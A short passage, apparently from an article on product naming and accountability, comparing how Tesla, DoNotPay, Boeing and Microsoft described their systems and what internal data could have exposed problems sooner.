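Tesla's and DoNotPay's ambitious names were public, so critics could compare them with the product. Boeing's modest description was much harder to challenge because people outside the company had never heard of the system and couldn't notice that a warning about it was missing. Customers also have little reason to complain about a product that sounds unremarkable, and regulators tend to focus on products that sound risky.

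The companies often had the information that would have exposed these problems sooner. Boeing had the simulator result six years before the first crash. Tesla's cars record when drivers stop paying attention, and Microsoft can measure how often Copilot gives bad advice. DoNotPay had no such figures because, according to the FTC, it had never run the tests.
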